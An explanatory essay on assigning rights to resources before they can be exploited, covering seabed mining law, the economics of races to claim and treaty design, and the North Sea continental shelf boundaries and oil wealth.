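# Assigning rights to resources before anyone can exploit them: the seabed, orbits, radio spectrum, Antarctica and the resources AI could open up

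## What it means to assign rights before extraction is possible

Advance allocation means deciding who may own, use or profit from a resource before it is technically or commercially possible to extract or use it. Governments have tried it for the minerals of the seabed, for Antarctica, for the Moon and, in part, for satellite orbits. The most elaborate attempt is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. States signed it at Montego Bay, Jamaica, on 10 December 1982, and added an agreement on its seabed-mining rules in July 1994; both texts are in the International Seabed Authority's *Law of the Sea* (2001). The negotiators decided who could mine the metals on the deep ocean floor, who would supervise the mining and who would share the proceeds. Nobody has yet mined those metals commercially. In November 2026 The Metals Company was still waiting for the United States government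 to rule on its permit application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

In radio, use came before the assignment of rights. Commercial traffic between ships and the shore began around 1900. The United States Congress first required stations to hold a licence in 1912, and it did not set up a commission to choose among applicants until February 1927, after broadcasting had made frequencies scarce. These dates come from a chapter on the economist Ronald Coase (Essential Scholars, 2023). Hazlett (1995), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, calls the years before 1927 a homesteading era, when a station gained its place on the dial by using it first.

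Two dates matter for any rule that assigns rights before extraction is possible. The first is the date the parties made the rule, and the second is the feasibility date, from which someone can exploit the resource at a profit. A successful test or a sale of rights does not mean the feasibility date has arrived. Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that a private company bid $6 million in November 2026 for access to 31.5 million acres of American federal waters. At about 19 cents an acre, the company was paying for the chance that mining will one day be profitable.

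Drafters have sometimes made feasibility the legal trigger for setting rules. The parties to the 1979 Moon Agreement undertook to set up a regime for lunar resources when exploitation "is about to become feasible". The phrase doesn't specify how close exploitation must be to profitable before they have to act. Martinez and Johnson (2026) point out in *Is space a Global Common?* that the parties have never set up the regime.

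| Resource | Date of the rule | Feasibility date | Allocation device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental shelf (the seabed next to a coast) | 1945 (US declaration); 1958 and 1982 (treaties) | Late 1940s in shallow water; about 1970 for North Sea oil | Boundary lines, with a revenue share far offshore |
| Deep seabed | 1982, revised 1994 | Not yet | Reserved mine sites, licences and revenue shares |
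| Satellite orbits | 1960s (filing queue); 1977 and 1988 (national allotments) | 1965 | Filing queue and national allotments |
| Radio spectrum (United States) | 1912 and 1927; auctions authorised in 1993 | About 1900 | Licences, later sold at auction |
| Antarctica | 1959; mining ban agreed in 1991 | Not yet | Suspended claims and a ban on mining |
| Outer space (mining) | 1967 and 1979 | Not yet | Ban on national claims, with rules on extraction postponed |

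Half of these resources have no date at which exploiting them becomes feasible. For satellite orbits, the date also depends on the country. In 1965, a communications company could earn money from a geostationary satellite, which stays above a fixed point on the equator. Most countries could not have bought or launched one for many years afterwards, so for them an orbital position set aside in 1988 was still allocated before they could use it.

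### The rights that a rule can assign

Sovereignty is the broadest of these rights: general authority over a territory, including its laws, taxes and borders. Coastal states have narrower rights over the continental shelf. Article 77 of the 1982 convention, in the United Nations' *Part VI. Continental Shelf*, gives them "sovereign rights" to explore the shelf and exploit its natural resources. These rights don't change the legal status of the water and air above, and other states may lay cables on the shelf. But even if a coastal state leaves its shelf untouched, nobody else may explore it without that state's express consent. The state doesn't have to occupy the shelf or announce a claim to hold these rights.

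Exclusive use is a right to occupy a place or use a frequency without interference, usually for a limited time and without owning it. A satellite operator holds an orbital position on these terms.

A licence to extract lets its holder take material away and sell it. Governments often issue a licence to explore first and decide about extraction later. American law on mining in international waters works this way, as the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) explains. Title to the minerals can also be deferred until extraction. Under Article 137 of the convention, minerals from the Area, the seabed beyond the limits of any country's jurisdiction, can be sold only once they have been recovered, and only under the rules of the International Seabed Authority (ISA), the treaty body that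 grants and supervises mineral rights there.

A share of revenue gives its holder money and no control. A landlocked country with no mining industry can have one.

Economists and political scientists divide ownership more finely. In 1992 Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, distinguished five rights over a shared resource:

- access, the right to enter it;
- withdrawal, the right to take its products;
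- management, the right to regulate how others use it;
- exclusion, the right to decide who gets access;
- alienation, the right to sell or lease the powers of management and exclusion.

Alaska's salmon fishers hold some of these rights without the others. They may sell their permits freely, but a state commission decides how many permits exist, and the fishers have no direct part in making the rules they fish under. Schlager and Ostrom call such people authorised users. A company with an ISA mining contract would be in much the same position. A country entitled only to a share of the proceeds has none of the five rights.

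The difference between having a right to use a resource and having a say in later rules matters especially when rights are assigned early. The first rules are based on guesses about technology and prices. When those guesses prove wrong, the parties that can rewrite the rules may gain more than those that held the original rights.

### Ownerless things, things open to all, and common heritage

Lawyers use three categories for a resource that lies outside every country. One is *res nullius*, a thing without an owner, which the first taker may keep. The classic example is the wild animal in Justinian's Institutes, a sixth-century textbook of Roman law. The translation in the Ames Foundation's *Part VII. Glossators* includes a dispute over what counts as taking. Some jurists thought that a hunter owned an animal once he had wounded it badly enough to catch it, for as long as he kept pursuing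 it. Justinian's compilers required actual capture, because so much can happen between the wound and the catch.

A rule of first possession gives a resource to whoever takes or claims it first, so anyone writing such a rule has to choose whether taking or claiming counts. Rewarding the taker favours those who already have the technology, while rewarding the claimant invites claims from people who may never use the resource. Operators claim a place in the queue for an orbit and its frequencies by sending a notice, called a filing, to the International Telecommunication Union. This gives them something like the rights of a hunter who has a claim to an animal while still chasing it.

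A *res communis* is open to everybody, and nobody can own it. The standard example is the high seas. But a fish caught there belongs to the fisher from the moment of capture, so Kiss (1985) concludes in *The Common Heritage of Mankind* that the sea is *res communis* while the fish and minerals in it are *res nullius*.

That conclusion is open to challenge for minerals, and Badreddine (2025), in *A Historical Perspective on Space Resource Exploitation*, collects the objections. Tommy Koh, president of the conference that negotiated the 1982 convention, thought fishing was a poor analogy for gathering manganese nodules, the metal-rich lumps that lie on the deep seabed. Nodules stay where they are, and a viable mining operation needs exclusive rights over a large area. The scholars Van Dyke and Yuen argued that the traditional freedoms of the sea cover only activities that leave everyone else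 free to do the same. Nodules do not renew themselves on any human timescale, and vigorous mining could exhaust the best sites within a few decades.

Space law has the same disagreement. Szaloky held that extraction turns a mineral into a new and separate thing, which the miner may own. Williams replied that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation covers the minerals too, and Badreddine agrees with Williams about what the treaty's drafters meant. Calling a place *res communis* therefore settles who may enter it, but not who owns what they remove.

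Common heritage of mankind is the principle that nobody may appropriate an area and that all peoples are to share its benefits. Wolfrum (1983), in *The Principle of the Common Heritage of Mankind*, calls the legal significance of the ban on appropriation "trifling", because a 1958 treaty had already ruled out claims of sovereignty over the high seas. Wolfrum identifies three elements as new: mankind is the party entitled to dispose of the resource, developing countries are favoured in its use, and an institution acts as trustee. All three appear in the convention's articles on the Area (United Nations, *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*). Under these articles, rights to the resources belong to "mankind as a whole", the ISA acts on its behalf, and the benefits are for everyone, with particular regard to developing states.

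Wolfrum cautions that the principle does not strictly require an international agency, because individual states could have administered the area on behalf of the international community. Wolfrum also cautions that mankind does not take part in the ISA directly. The ISA is an organisation of states, so any benefit to people at large has to pass through governments.

The label is also a poor guide to the actual legal arrangement. Kiss found most of the features of common heritage in the Antarctic system, whose treaties never use the phrase. Martinez and Johnson point out that the Outer Space Treaty describes the exploration and use of space, but not space itself, as the province of all mankind. *The Maps of International Law* (2014) makes a harsher criticism, that all three categories have often helped to legitimate the exercise of political and economic power.

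### Six questions for any regime

A regime's practical terms are more informative than its legal category. These terms set who may claim a resource, how much, under what conditions of use, who shares the proceeds, who enforces the rules, and how the parties can change them.

Only the adjacent state may claim the continental shelf, and a measured line determines how much it gets, whereas the Roman law of hunting let anyone claim whatever they had the skill to catch. A coastal state also keeps its shelf rights whether or not it uses them. Elsewhere, governments have imposed use-it-or-lose-it rules, which cancel a right unless its holder uses the resource by a deadline. When a resource is still out of reach, having no deadline lets a claimant hold a right unused for decades, but a strict deadline makes the countries that most need a reservation forfeit it before they have the technology to use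 it.

Promises to share proceeds vary in how much they commit anyone to. Article 140 of the convention obliges the ISA to provide for "equitable sharing" of the financial benefits of deep-sea mining, but sets no percentage or formula. Enforcement falls largely to the sponsoring state, the ISA member that vouches for a mining company and must supervise it. Under Article 139, a state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures to secure compliance is not liable for damage its company causes by breaking the rules.

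Some treaties contain a review clause, which sets when and how the parties may reopen the terms, and some prohibit changes to part of the text. Wolfrum notes that Article 311 of the 1982 convention prohibits amendments to the common heritage principle. But states can still revise the rules that put the principle into effect, as they did in the 1994 agreement.

### Held up, captured or untested

A rule has held up if it still determined who got the resource after the feasibility date. If companies mine under a rival licensing system, the original treaty has not held up, even if it remains in force and its governing body still meets.

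A rule is captured if it stayed in force while its benefits went mainly to parties other than those it was meant to serve. Judging this requires evidence of whom its negotiators meant to benefit and who received the money. A rule can hold up and still be captured. Suppose a treaty reserves a mine site for poor countries, and a foreign company obtains the site through a local subsidiary and keeps nearly all the profit. The reservation held up because it determined who got the site, but it was also captured because the profit went mainly to a company it wasn't meant to serve.

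A rule is untested, and so cannot count as a success, if its resource has not yet been worth exploiting. A little algebra shows why. Let *V* be the value of the resource to a party, *C* the cost of extracting it, *B* the cost of breaking the rule (through lawsuits, sanctions or lost customers), and *S* whatever the party receives by obeying. The party's outside option, meaning what it can obtain by ignoring or leaving the agreement, is worth *V* − *C* − *B*. A self-interested party obeys as long as *S* is at least that large.

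Before the feasibility date, *V* is smaller than *C*, so the outside option is negative even if *B* is zero. A rule with no penalty therefore survives as easily as one with severe penalties. Obedience is evidence about *S* and *B* only once *V* exceeds *C*.

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty had twelve original parties. Those that had already claimed territory did not renounce their claims, as Kiss notes, but all twelve accepted inspections and a ban on non-peaceful use. This may have prevented real conflicts, but it is not evidence that the ban on mining would survive the discovery of a profitable ore body, because nobody has yet had to give one up.

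Before extraction is profitable, an agreement's breakdown is more informative than its survival. A party that leaves at that point values the prospect of profit, or some unrelated political gain, more than staying. Saudi Arabia, for example, withdrew from the Moon Agreement in 2024, when no lunar mine was operating.

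## Why settle ownership early, and what can go wrong

Economists generally expect property rights to emerge as a resource becomes more valuable. Demsetz (1967) argued in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* that people create them when the gains exceed the cost of defining and policing them. The gains come from making users bear the effects of what they do. A hunter who kills too many animals on open land leaves fewer for everyone else, but has no reason to hold back because other hunters will take whatever he spares. The owner of a hunting ground can hold back and profit next year. But someone has to mark the boundary and punish trespassers, which isn't worth doing while the animals are worth little.

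Demsetz took his main evidence from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's research on the Montagnais, who lived around Quebec. Leacock found no sign of private hunting land in the record of a Jesuit who spent the winter of 1633–34 with them. The European fur trade then raised the price of furs and the amount of hunting. An account from 1723 describes hunters cutting their crests into trees to mark their own ground, and by the middle of the century these territories were fairly stable. The oldest and most complete territories lay near the early centres of the fur trade. Similar rights did not develop on the southwestern plains, where the animals had less commercial value and wandered too far for boundaries to be much use.

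This is a problem for advance allocation because a mine site earns nothing before the feasibility date, while the costs of surveying it, negotiating over it and keeping others out begin at once. Demsetz made a similar point about farming peoples who had to abandon their fields for several years after each crop. Owners would have had to police the land through years with no sizeable harvest.

The case for assigning rights sooner therefore depends on a benefit that arrives before the income does. One possible benefit is more investment. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, show that people invest less when they might lose what their investment produces. Suppose a machine costs 100 and will bring in 120 a year later, with interest at 5%. It is worth buying if the owner is sure of keeping the proceeds, but a one-in-eight chance of losing them reduces the expected profit to zero. A mining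 company that must spend years developing equipment therefore has reason to want a secure title before it starts.

### The race to claim

The better-known benefit is avoiding a race. Under a rule of first possession, everyone who expects a resource to become valuable has a reason to claim it before others do. Barzel's *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968) analysed this problem for inventions, and Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986) applied the same model to land.

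Haddock imagines farmers in the east looking at an empty plot in the west. Their labour and equipment earn 200 a year where they are. In the west, the same resources would earn less at first, but the amount rises by 10 each year and will eventually reach 200. The best time to move is when it reaches 200. But a farmer who waits until then will find the plot occupied, so it pays to move a year early and accept 190, or two years early and accept 180. At a discount rate of 10%, someone moves ten years early, when the plot yields half of what the eastern farm does. The early losses then equal the later profits in present value, so society gains nothing from the new land.

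A simpler calculation shows how early a race can begin. Suppose a right will be worth 100 on the feasibility date, and claiming it costs 10 at any time. A lone claimant would wait until that date, pay 10 and keep 90. With many identical rivals, each tries to claim slightly before the rest, until the present value of the right has fallen to the cost of claiming it. At 5% interest, compounded continuously, that happens *s* years before the feasibility date, where

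100 × e^(−0.05*s*) = 10, so *s* = ln(10) / 0.05 ≈ 46 years.

The winner gets the resource but no profit, so the gain of 90 is lost. If the winner had saved the 10 instead, it would have grown to 100 by the feasibility date, which is what the right is worth.

Making claims cheaper does not solve the problem. If claiming cost 1 instead of 10, the race would start about 92 years early. When a claim takes little more than paperwork, as with speculative satellite filings, people can afford to make it long before they can use the resource.

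The race wastes the right's entire value only if the rivals are identical. Lueck and Miceli show that a claimant with lower costs keeps the value of that advantage. In the example, someone who could claim for 5 would only need to move just before the rivals whose cost is 10. The right would then be worth 10, leaving a profit of 5, equivalent to 50 by the feasibility date. If everybody knew who had the lowest costs, there might be no race, because the others would have no reason to enter.

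Studies of actual races disagree about how wasteful they were. Lueck and Miceli list Anderson and Hill's *The Race for Property Rights* (1990) among the critiques that found that homesteading, the granting of land to settlers who occupied it, caused wasteful races. They also list work on homesteading, mining, patents and broadcasting that found little waste. Leonard and Libecap studied claims to water in the western United States and found no basis for concluding that even a rush was completely wasteful. Each round of claims gave later claimants information about where the good sites were.

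The legal scholar Epstein defended first possession on other grounds, arguing that the rule is simple, more reliable than its rivals and good at coping with error. Haddock accepted a limited version of the rule for things nobody can describe in advance, such as inventions, because a reward encourages people to look for them. That reason doesn't apply to the deep seabed or the Moon, because everyone already knows they exist.

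For resources like these, Haddock preferred that a government take title first and auction the rights once someone can use them. Bidders would then pay the expected profit to the treasury instead of spending it on a race to claim the resource. Outside national borders, though, no government has a title to sell, and Haddock conceded that governments would race each other to seize it. A treaty can stop that race only if the states that might win it agree to stop competing.

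### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

States may find it easier to agree while they are unsure who will win. The economist Harsanyi gave this idea a mathematical form in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He imagined someone choosing between social arrangements who had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his conclusion that a rational chooser would judge each arrangement by the average utility, or wellbeing, of everyone in it.

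In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls popularized a similar thought experiment, the "veil of ignorance". Rawls's choosers don't know whether they will be rich or poor, or how likely each outcome is, so they focus on how the worst-off will fare.

Both versions ask people to pretend to be uncertain, whereas the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan relied on uncertainty that people really have. Buchanan's usual example, as Econlib explains, was accident law. Drivers know a lot about themselves, but not whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly all of them could accept the same liability rule. Brennan and Buchanan thought the uncertainty would be greatest for rules that cover many cases and last a long time. A dairy farmer who would fight a cut in milk subsidies might still support a general rule against all price controls.

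Ligor and Matthews of RAND (2022), in *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance*, applied the argument to space. They argue that the rules for asteroids should be written now, while nobody knows which country or company will profit. They compare waiting to a baseball game in which the teams must decide what counts as a home run after the ball has hit the foul pole. They also argue that countries won't pay for cleanup in proportion to the debris they have already left, because each knows what it would owe, but that they might accept a charge on future debris.

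Their example of a successful early rule is the Outer Space Treaty's ban on contaminating other worlds. NASA destroyed its Cassini probe in 2017 to protect Saturn's moon Enceladus, fifty years after the treaty. But Cassini was almost out of fuel, so NASA gave up little by obeying the rule.

An early bargain can be attractive to countries that dislike risk. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of being the one that can exploit a resource worth 100, and each country's utility is the square root of the amount it receives. Each extra unit is then worth less than the one before, which makes the countries averse to risk. Without a deal, each expects a utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. If they agree to split the resource equally, each is sure of √50, or about 7.07, so both prefer the split.

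A deal can benefit both countries even when the odds are uneven. A country with a probability *p* of winning expects a utility of 10*p* without a deal, so it will accept half as long as *p* is below about 71%. A stronger favourite will want more. With a 90% chance of winning, it needs at least 81 out of 100, while its rival will settle for as little as 1. Both gain from any deal that gives the favourite between 81 and 99, but the terms will reflect the odds, which limits how fair an early agreement can be. A country with no rockets and no prospect of getting any has no chance of winning that it could trade for a share.

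Enforcing the bargain is harder. Once the resource is exploitable and one country can take all 100, an equal split requires it to hand over 50. It no longer needs the insurance that the agreement gave it, so it gains by defecting unless the penalty exceeds 50. If the resource turns out to be worth 1,000, the penalty has to exceed 500, although the other parties' power to punish may not have grown. A bargain between the United States and China made before either has superintelligent AI would face the same problem.

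80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that states might agree more readily about the very distant future because they care so little about gains that far away, though it adds that this is not obviously borne out in practice. The same indifference also makes their promises less reliable. At 5% interest, a payment of 100 due in 46 years is worth about 10 today, so a government can promise it cheaply and leave a successor to find the money.

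### The case for waiting

Deciding early also has a drawback when the decision is hard to undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about environmental choices. If a government might learn more about the value of a wild area, keeping the area intact preserves the chance to use that knowledge, and losing that chance counts against developing it. Investors face the same problem. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* compares an irreversible investment to a financial option and explains that waiting can be worthwhile even when investing now would be profitable, because something better may turn up.

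Assigning ownership is often irreversible too. Suppose negotiators must choose between two sets of rules, each suited to a different mining technology, and the two technologies are equally likely to succeed. The right rules would produce benefits of 100 and the wrong ones 40. Choosing now gives an expected benefit of 70, while choosing after the technology is clear gives 100. Nobody can mine in the meantime, so waiting doesn't reduce output. But by then the likely winner may refuse to negotiate. In this example, waiting is still better unless the chance of ending up with no rules, and therefore no benefit, is above 30%.

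History gives us reason to worry about setting the wrong rules. Haddock points out that few people in 1400 would have seen that a right to all new lands west of Spain conflicted with a right to all new lands east of it. Nobody in the 1700s could have allocated the radio spectrum, because nobody knew it existed. The Outer Space Treaty has smaller gaps of this kind. Ligor and Matthews note that states have not agreed on definitions of "debris", "interference" or "contamination", which lets them claim that blowing up a satellite does not break the treaty.

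An early rule can also choose the wrong owner. Allen (2020), discussing work by the legal scholars Oliar and Stern, describes the danger of giving property to someone who cannot complete the task of ownership. In principle, that owner can sell to someone who can. Ronald Coase argued that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the resource ends up in its most productive use whoever owned it first. But the first owner keeps the sale price, so a mistaken allocation can give the money to the wrong people even if it doesn't harm production.

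Such mistakes are difficult to correct later. Haddock thought first possession was a wasteful way to create titles, but he still wanted courts to enforce the titles it had already created, because owners won't invest if they expect to lose their property. Vested interests can also form if negotiators wait. Lueck and Miceli observe that the users with the lowest costs can profit from a resource open to all, which gives them a reason to oppose any system of rights. If several companies are already mining when negotiations begin, those companies or their governments will take part.

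### Treaties with expiry dates

Allocating rights for only a few years is a compromise between deciding now and waiting, because the parties can bargain again when they know more. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement divided export quotas this way. Its members changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983 as the market shifted.

*The Continent of International Law* (2016), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, examines how common such terms are in a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement has a finite duration, as do more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. States have to choose this deliberately, because under international law a treaty lasts indefinitely by default, and there is a presumption against leaving one that has no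 exit clause. The typical agreement also lets its members withdraw, but it has no escape clause and does not create an intergovernmental body.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) tested a formal model on a random sample and found that states use time limits more when the future is less certain and when they are more averse to risk, and less when the limits are burdensome. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds that the choice depends on existing laws and institutions.

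These results seem to conflict with Brennan and Buchanan's argument that long-lasting rules should be easier to agree on because nobody can tell whom they will favour. Permanence also raises the stakes, which gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements with no time limit took twice as long to negotiate as those with one, which suggests that the second effect is stronger. Some of that gap may arise because states reserve permanent terms for their hardest problems. The sample also consists mostly of ordinary cooperation, where the parties start to benefit soon after signing, and few treaties divide something that nobody can yet use.

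A time limit has a particular drawback for advance allocation. If the first term ends after exploitation becomes feasible, the parties renegotiate knowing who is ahead, and the leader can demand better terms or let the agreement lapse. Renegotiating earlier preserves more of the original uncertainty about who will lead, but the parties must then guess when exploitation will become feasible, and a fixed calendar date could easily miss it.

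### Which designs should last

On this theory, an allocation is most likely to last if the party best able to ignore it loses little by obeying. In the earlier example, a 90–10 split that gives the larger share to whichever country can exploit the resource leaves each country with an expected utility of about 6.32, compared with 7.07 for an equal split and 5 for no deal. The unequal split therefore provides nearly two-thirds of the insurance benefit, but a penalty of just over 10 is enough to deter the stronger country from breaking it, compared with just over 50 for the equal split. Generous revenue shares are therefore likely to be the first terms to break down, unless the recipients control something the miner needs, such as a market, a port or a legal title that banks will accept.

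Deadlines for using a right should reduce the race to claim it early. If an unused claim lapsed after 15 years, nobody in the earlier example would claim 46 years ahead. The earliest useful claim would cost 10 for a right worth about 47, although rivals might then spend much of the difference trying to claim first. Exempting countries that need longer would protect their claims, but it would also give them a strong reason to sell or lease their sites to foreign companies that are ready to use them.

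## Dividing the seabed near the coast: the continental shelf and the North Sea

The continental shelf is the clearest case of governments dividing a resource before it produced large wealth. On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman claimed the natural resources of the seabed off the American coast for the United States. The same day, *Executive Order 9633* (Truman, 1945) put the Secretary of the Interior in charge of them until Congress could pass a law. The US Government's *Presidential Proclamation No. 2667* (1945) cites experts who thought extraction was already practicable or soon would be, so the claim came only shortly before extraction became feasible.

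Truman, in *Policy of the United States with Respect to the Natural Resources*, gave four reasons why the nearest country should have control. Offshore operations depend on cooperation and protection from the shore. The shelf is an extension of the country's land mass and so "naturally appurtenant" to it. Oil pools often begin under the land and continue out to sea. A country also has to watch what happens off its coast for its own protection. These reasons favour the nearest country whether or not it has an oil industry, which probably made it easier for other governments to copy Truman than to oppose him. A list by the American Branch of the International Law Association (1950) includes a Mexican proclamation one month after Truman's and decrees by Chile and Peru in 1947. Argentina had already issued its first decree in January 1944. Chile and Peru have narrow shelves, and they claimed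 the sea out to 200 nautical miles instead.

### A boundary that moves with technology

Governments agreed on a common definition of the shelf in Geneva on 29 April 1958. Article 1 of the *1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf* (Centre for International Law, 1958) defines it as the seabed adjacent to the coast, out to a depth of 200 metres or, beyond that, to wherever the depth of the water "admits of the exploitation" of its resources. An early commentary, *Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf*, said the convention's main shortcomings were in Articles 1 and 2.

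The second half of the definition, the exploitability clause, makes the boundary depend on engineering. Suppose the seabed off a country reaches a depth of 200 metres at 100 kilometres from the coast, falls steadily to 4,000 metres at 200 kilometres, and then stays flat across the ocean.

- While nobody can work below 200 metres, the country's shelf ends at 100 kilometres.
- When a company somewhere learns to work at 2,100 metres, the shelf extends to 150 kilometres.
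- When a company can work at 4,000 metres, the shelf extends to 200 kilometres and then across the whole plain, until it meets the shelf of a country on the other side.

The boundary moves slowly down the slope and then jumps. If the test is what the world's best equipment can do, the country gains this seabed without doing anything. The text doesn't specify whose equipment counts or whether extraction has to be profitable. The only other limit is the word "adjacent", for which the text gives no distance.

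The clause worked well to avoid a race, because every patch of seabed near a coast had an owner before anyone could reach it. But each improvement in drilling reduced the area left to everyone else. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned of this in a 1967 speech.

### Drawing lines before the discoveries

Most of the North Sea is shallower than 200 metres, so its coastal states mainly had to decide where one country's shelf ended and the next one's began. The usual method was the median or equidistance line, on which every point is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts.

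Britain and Norway agreed on a boundary based on equidistance on 10 March 1965. The United Nations' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1965) lists eight points by latitude and longitude and joins them with arcs, allowing small departures from strict equidistance for administrative convenience. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *UK-Norwegian boundary treaty* (2017), Britain accepted measurements from the outermost rocks along the Norwegian coast, while measurements on its own side started from the low-water shoreline. Between two facing coasts, counting a rock 10 kilometres out to sea moves the line about 5 kilometres towards the other country.

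The negotiators knew little about what they were dividing. In February 1958 (the date given in Offshore Norge's *Norway's petroleum history*), Norway's Geological Survey told the foreign ministry that it could discount the chances of finding coal, oil or sulphur off the coast. In *Norway proclaims sovereignty over NCS*, Meland (2017) says this is probably why the government took seven years to ratify the Geneva convention.

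The governments had reason to expect some gas or oil, but no good way to tell whose side would have more. The discovery of gas at Groningen in the Netherlands in 1959 made people reconsider the North Sea, as the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Norway’s oil history in 5 minutes* recounts. In October 1962 the American company Phillips Petroleum wrote to the Norwegian government that the Dutch gas basin might extend into Norway's part of the sea. Phillips offered to carry out a seismic survey in return for a concession, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. Norway proclaimed its rights over the shelf seven months later. Gjerde, in *Could Ekofisk have been Danish?*, suggests that the talks could have caused greater conflict if more people had expected oil off Norway.

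Norway also had a geographical problem because the Norwegian Trench, a deep valley in the seabed, runs close to its coast. The trench is 300 to 400 metres deep off the south-west and reaches about 700 metres further east. Under a strict 200-metre depth limit, Norway's shelf would have ended at the near side of the trench, leaving the shallower seabed beyond it to other countries. Norway's foreign ministry chose not to emphasise the trench when it drafted the 1963 decree. In the 1965 talks, Britain agreed to ignore the trench, treating it as a chance depression in a continuous shelf.

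Norway could eventually have used the exploitability clause to argue its claim to the trench, where it later built the Troll A gas platform in about 300 metres of water. But by then, other countries could have been producing oil on the far side for two decades.

Denmark had more reason to object, because its own seabed was only 30 to 50 metres deep and the area beyond the trench might have fallen to it. But Denmark also wanted a median line in its negotiations with West Germany, so, as Gjerde explains, it could hardly insist on a different principle against Norway. In 1964 the Danes asked for a secret supplement that would let them rescind the Norwegian deal if they failed to get a median line with Germany. Egil Amlie, a member of the Norwegian delegation, called the request an affront. Denmark signed a median-line treaty with Norway on 8 December 1965 (United Nations, *Agreement between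 Denmark and Norway*, 1965). Because there were many negotiating sessions, the outcome would not have depended much on one minister, though a popular story blames it on a Danish foreign minister who had drunk too much whisky.

Four years later, Phillips found the Ekofisk oil field on the Norwegian side.

### How much each side received

Companies had sold 8.9 billion cubic metres of oil equivalent, or about 56 billion barrels, from Norway's shelf by the end of 2025, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Resource accounts for the Norwegian shelf as per 31.12.2025*. Britain's shelf had produced 47.7 billion barrels by the end of 2024, according to the North Sea Transition Authority's *Reserves and resources as at end 2024*.

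Both totals include other waters, so they overstate what the North Sea boundaries divided. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *The petroleum resources on the Norwegian Continental Shelf* (2019) attributes about 37.5 billion barrels to Norway's part of the North Sea by the end of 2018, roughly four-fifths of the national total at that time.

The median line therefore gave both countries enormous wealth, but Norway's has lasted longer. Its North Sea fields alone sold about 1.1 billion barrels in 2025 and had about 9.6 billion left in reserves, based on figures in the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Resources per sea area*. Britain's entire shelf produced 401 million barrels that year, according to the North Sea Transition Authority's *Industry boosts efficiency to deliver millions more barrels from existing fields*, and it had 2.9 billion in reserves at the end of 2024.

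Gjerde names Ekofisk, Valhall and Hod among the fields that might have been Danish if Norway's shelf had ended at the trench. By the end of 2018, those three fields had produced about 5.1 billion barrels.

### West Germany's challenge

Equidistance works badly for a country at the back of a bay. Suppose a square bay has sides 200 kilometres long, and one country owns the back shore while two neighbours own the side shores. All three coasts are the same length, but the median lines run inwards from the back corners and meet 100 kilometres out, so the country at the back gets a triangle of 10,000 square kilometres. Each neighbour gets 15,000 square kilometres within the bay, and the two divide everything beyond its mouth between them.

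West Germany was in roughly this position between Denmark and the Netherlands. It accepted equidistance near the shore, in treaties with the Netherlands in 1964 and Denmark in 1965, but refused to extend the lines further. Its negotiators argued that the states should cut up the sea like a cake, taking some account of each country's area and population. In February 1967 the three governments submitted the dispute to the International Court of Justice. West Germany had never ratified the 1958 convention, so its neighbours had to show that equidistance bound it anyway.

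The judges rejected that argument by 11 votes to 6, according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*. In the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), they told the three countries to negotiate boundaries on equitable principles. But they also refused to divide the sea into fair shares because, according to the headnotes in *Das Urteil des Internationalen Gerichtshofes vom 20. Februar 1969* (1969), this would be incompatible with the shelf's natural attachment to the coastal state, which was Truman's second reason. On this view, each country already owned the extension of its own land, and the court only had to help locate the edges. West Germany could therefore base its case on the shape of its coast but not on the size of its population.

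In 1971 Denmark and West Germany agreed on the rest of their boundary. They kept the short section from 1965, as Sovereign Limits' *Denmark–Germany (North Sea)* describes. Denmark gave up several areas that would have been on its side of a median line, and the Netherlands gave up seabed in a separate agreement. West Germany's sector now reached the British line in the middle of the sea, separating the Danish and Dutch sectors, which had previously met.

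Because of this transfer, the North Sea's reputation for settling its boundaries early is only partly deserved. The two neighbours that had treated equidistance as binding lost seabed at about the time North Sea oil became profitable. Only the lines that both sides had signed survived. Norway's line with Denmark was one of these, but it might not have survived if Norway had accepted the secret supplement. Gjerde reports that *Norsk oljehistorie*, a three-volume history of Norwegian oil, concludes that Denmark would probably have gained little even then, because Norway's long coast gave it a strong case under either principle.

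According to Sovereign Limits' *The North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, the judgment led states to put equity ahead of equidistance in later negotiations, although median lines remain common. The judgment was the first international ruling on a maritime boundary beyond the territorial sea, and *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (2015) counts about twenty such rulings since.

### Fields that cross a line

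Oil and gas flow towards whichever well lowers the pressure, so a country can drain part of a shared field from its own side of the boundary. If each side expects this, both will drill too many wells and pump too fast. A boundary is supposed to prevent a race to extract the oil and gas, but on its own it only makes the race smaller.

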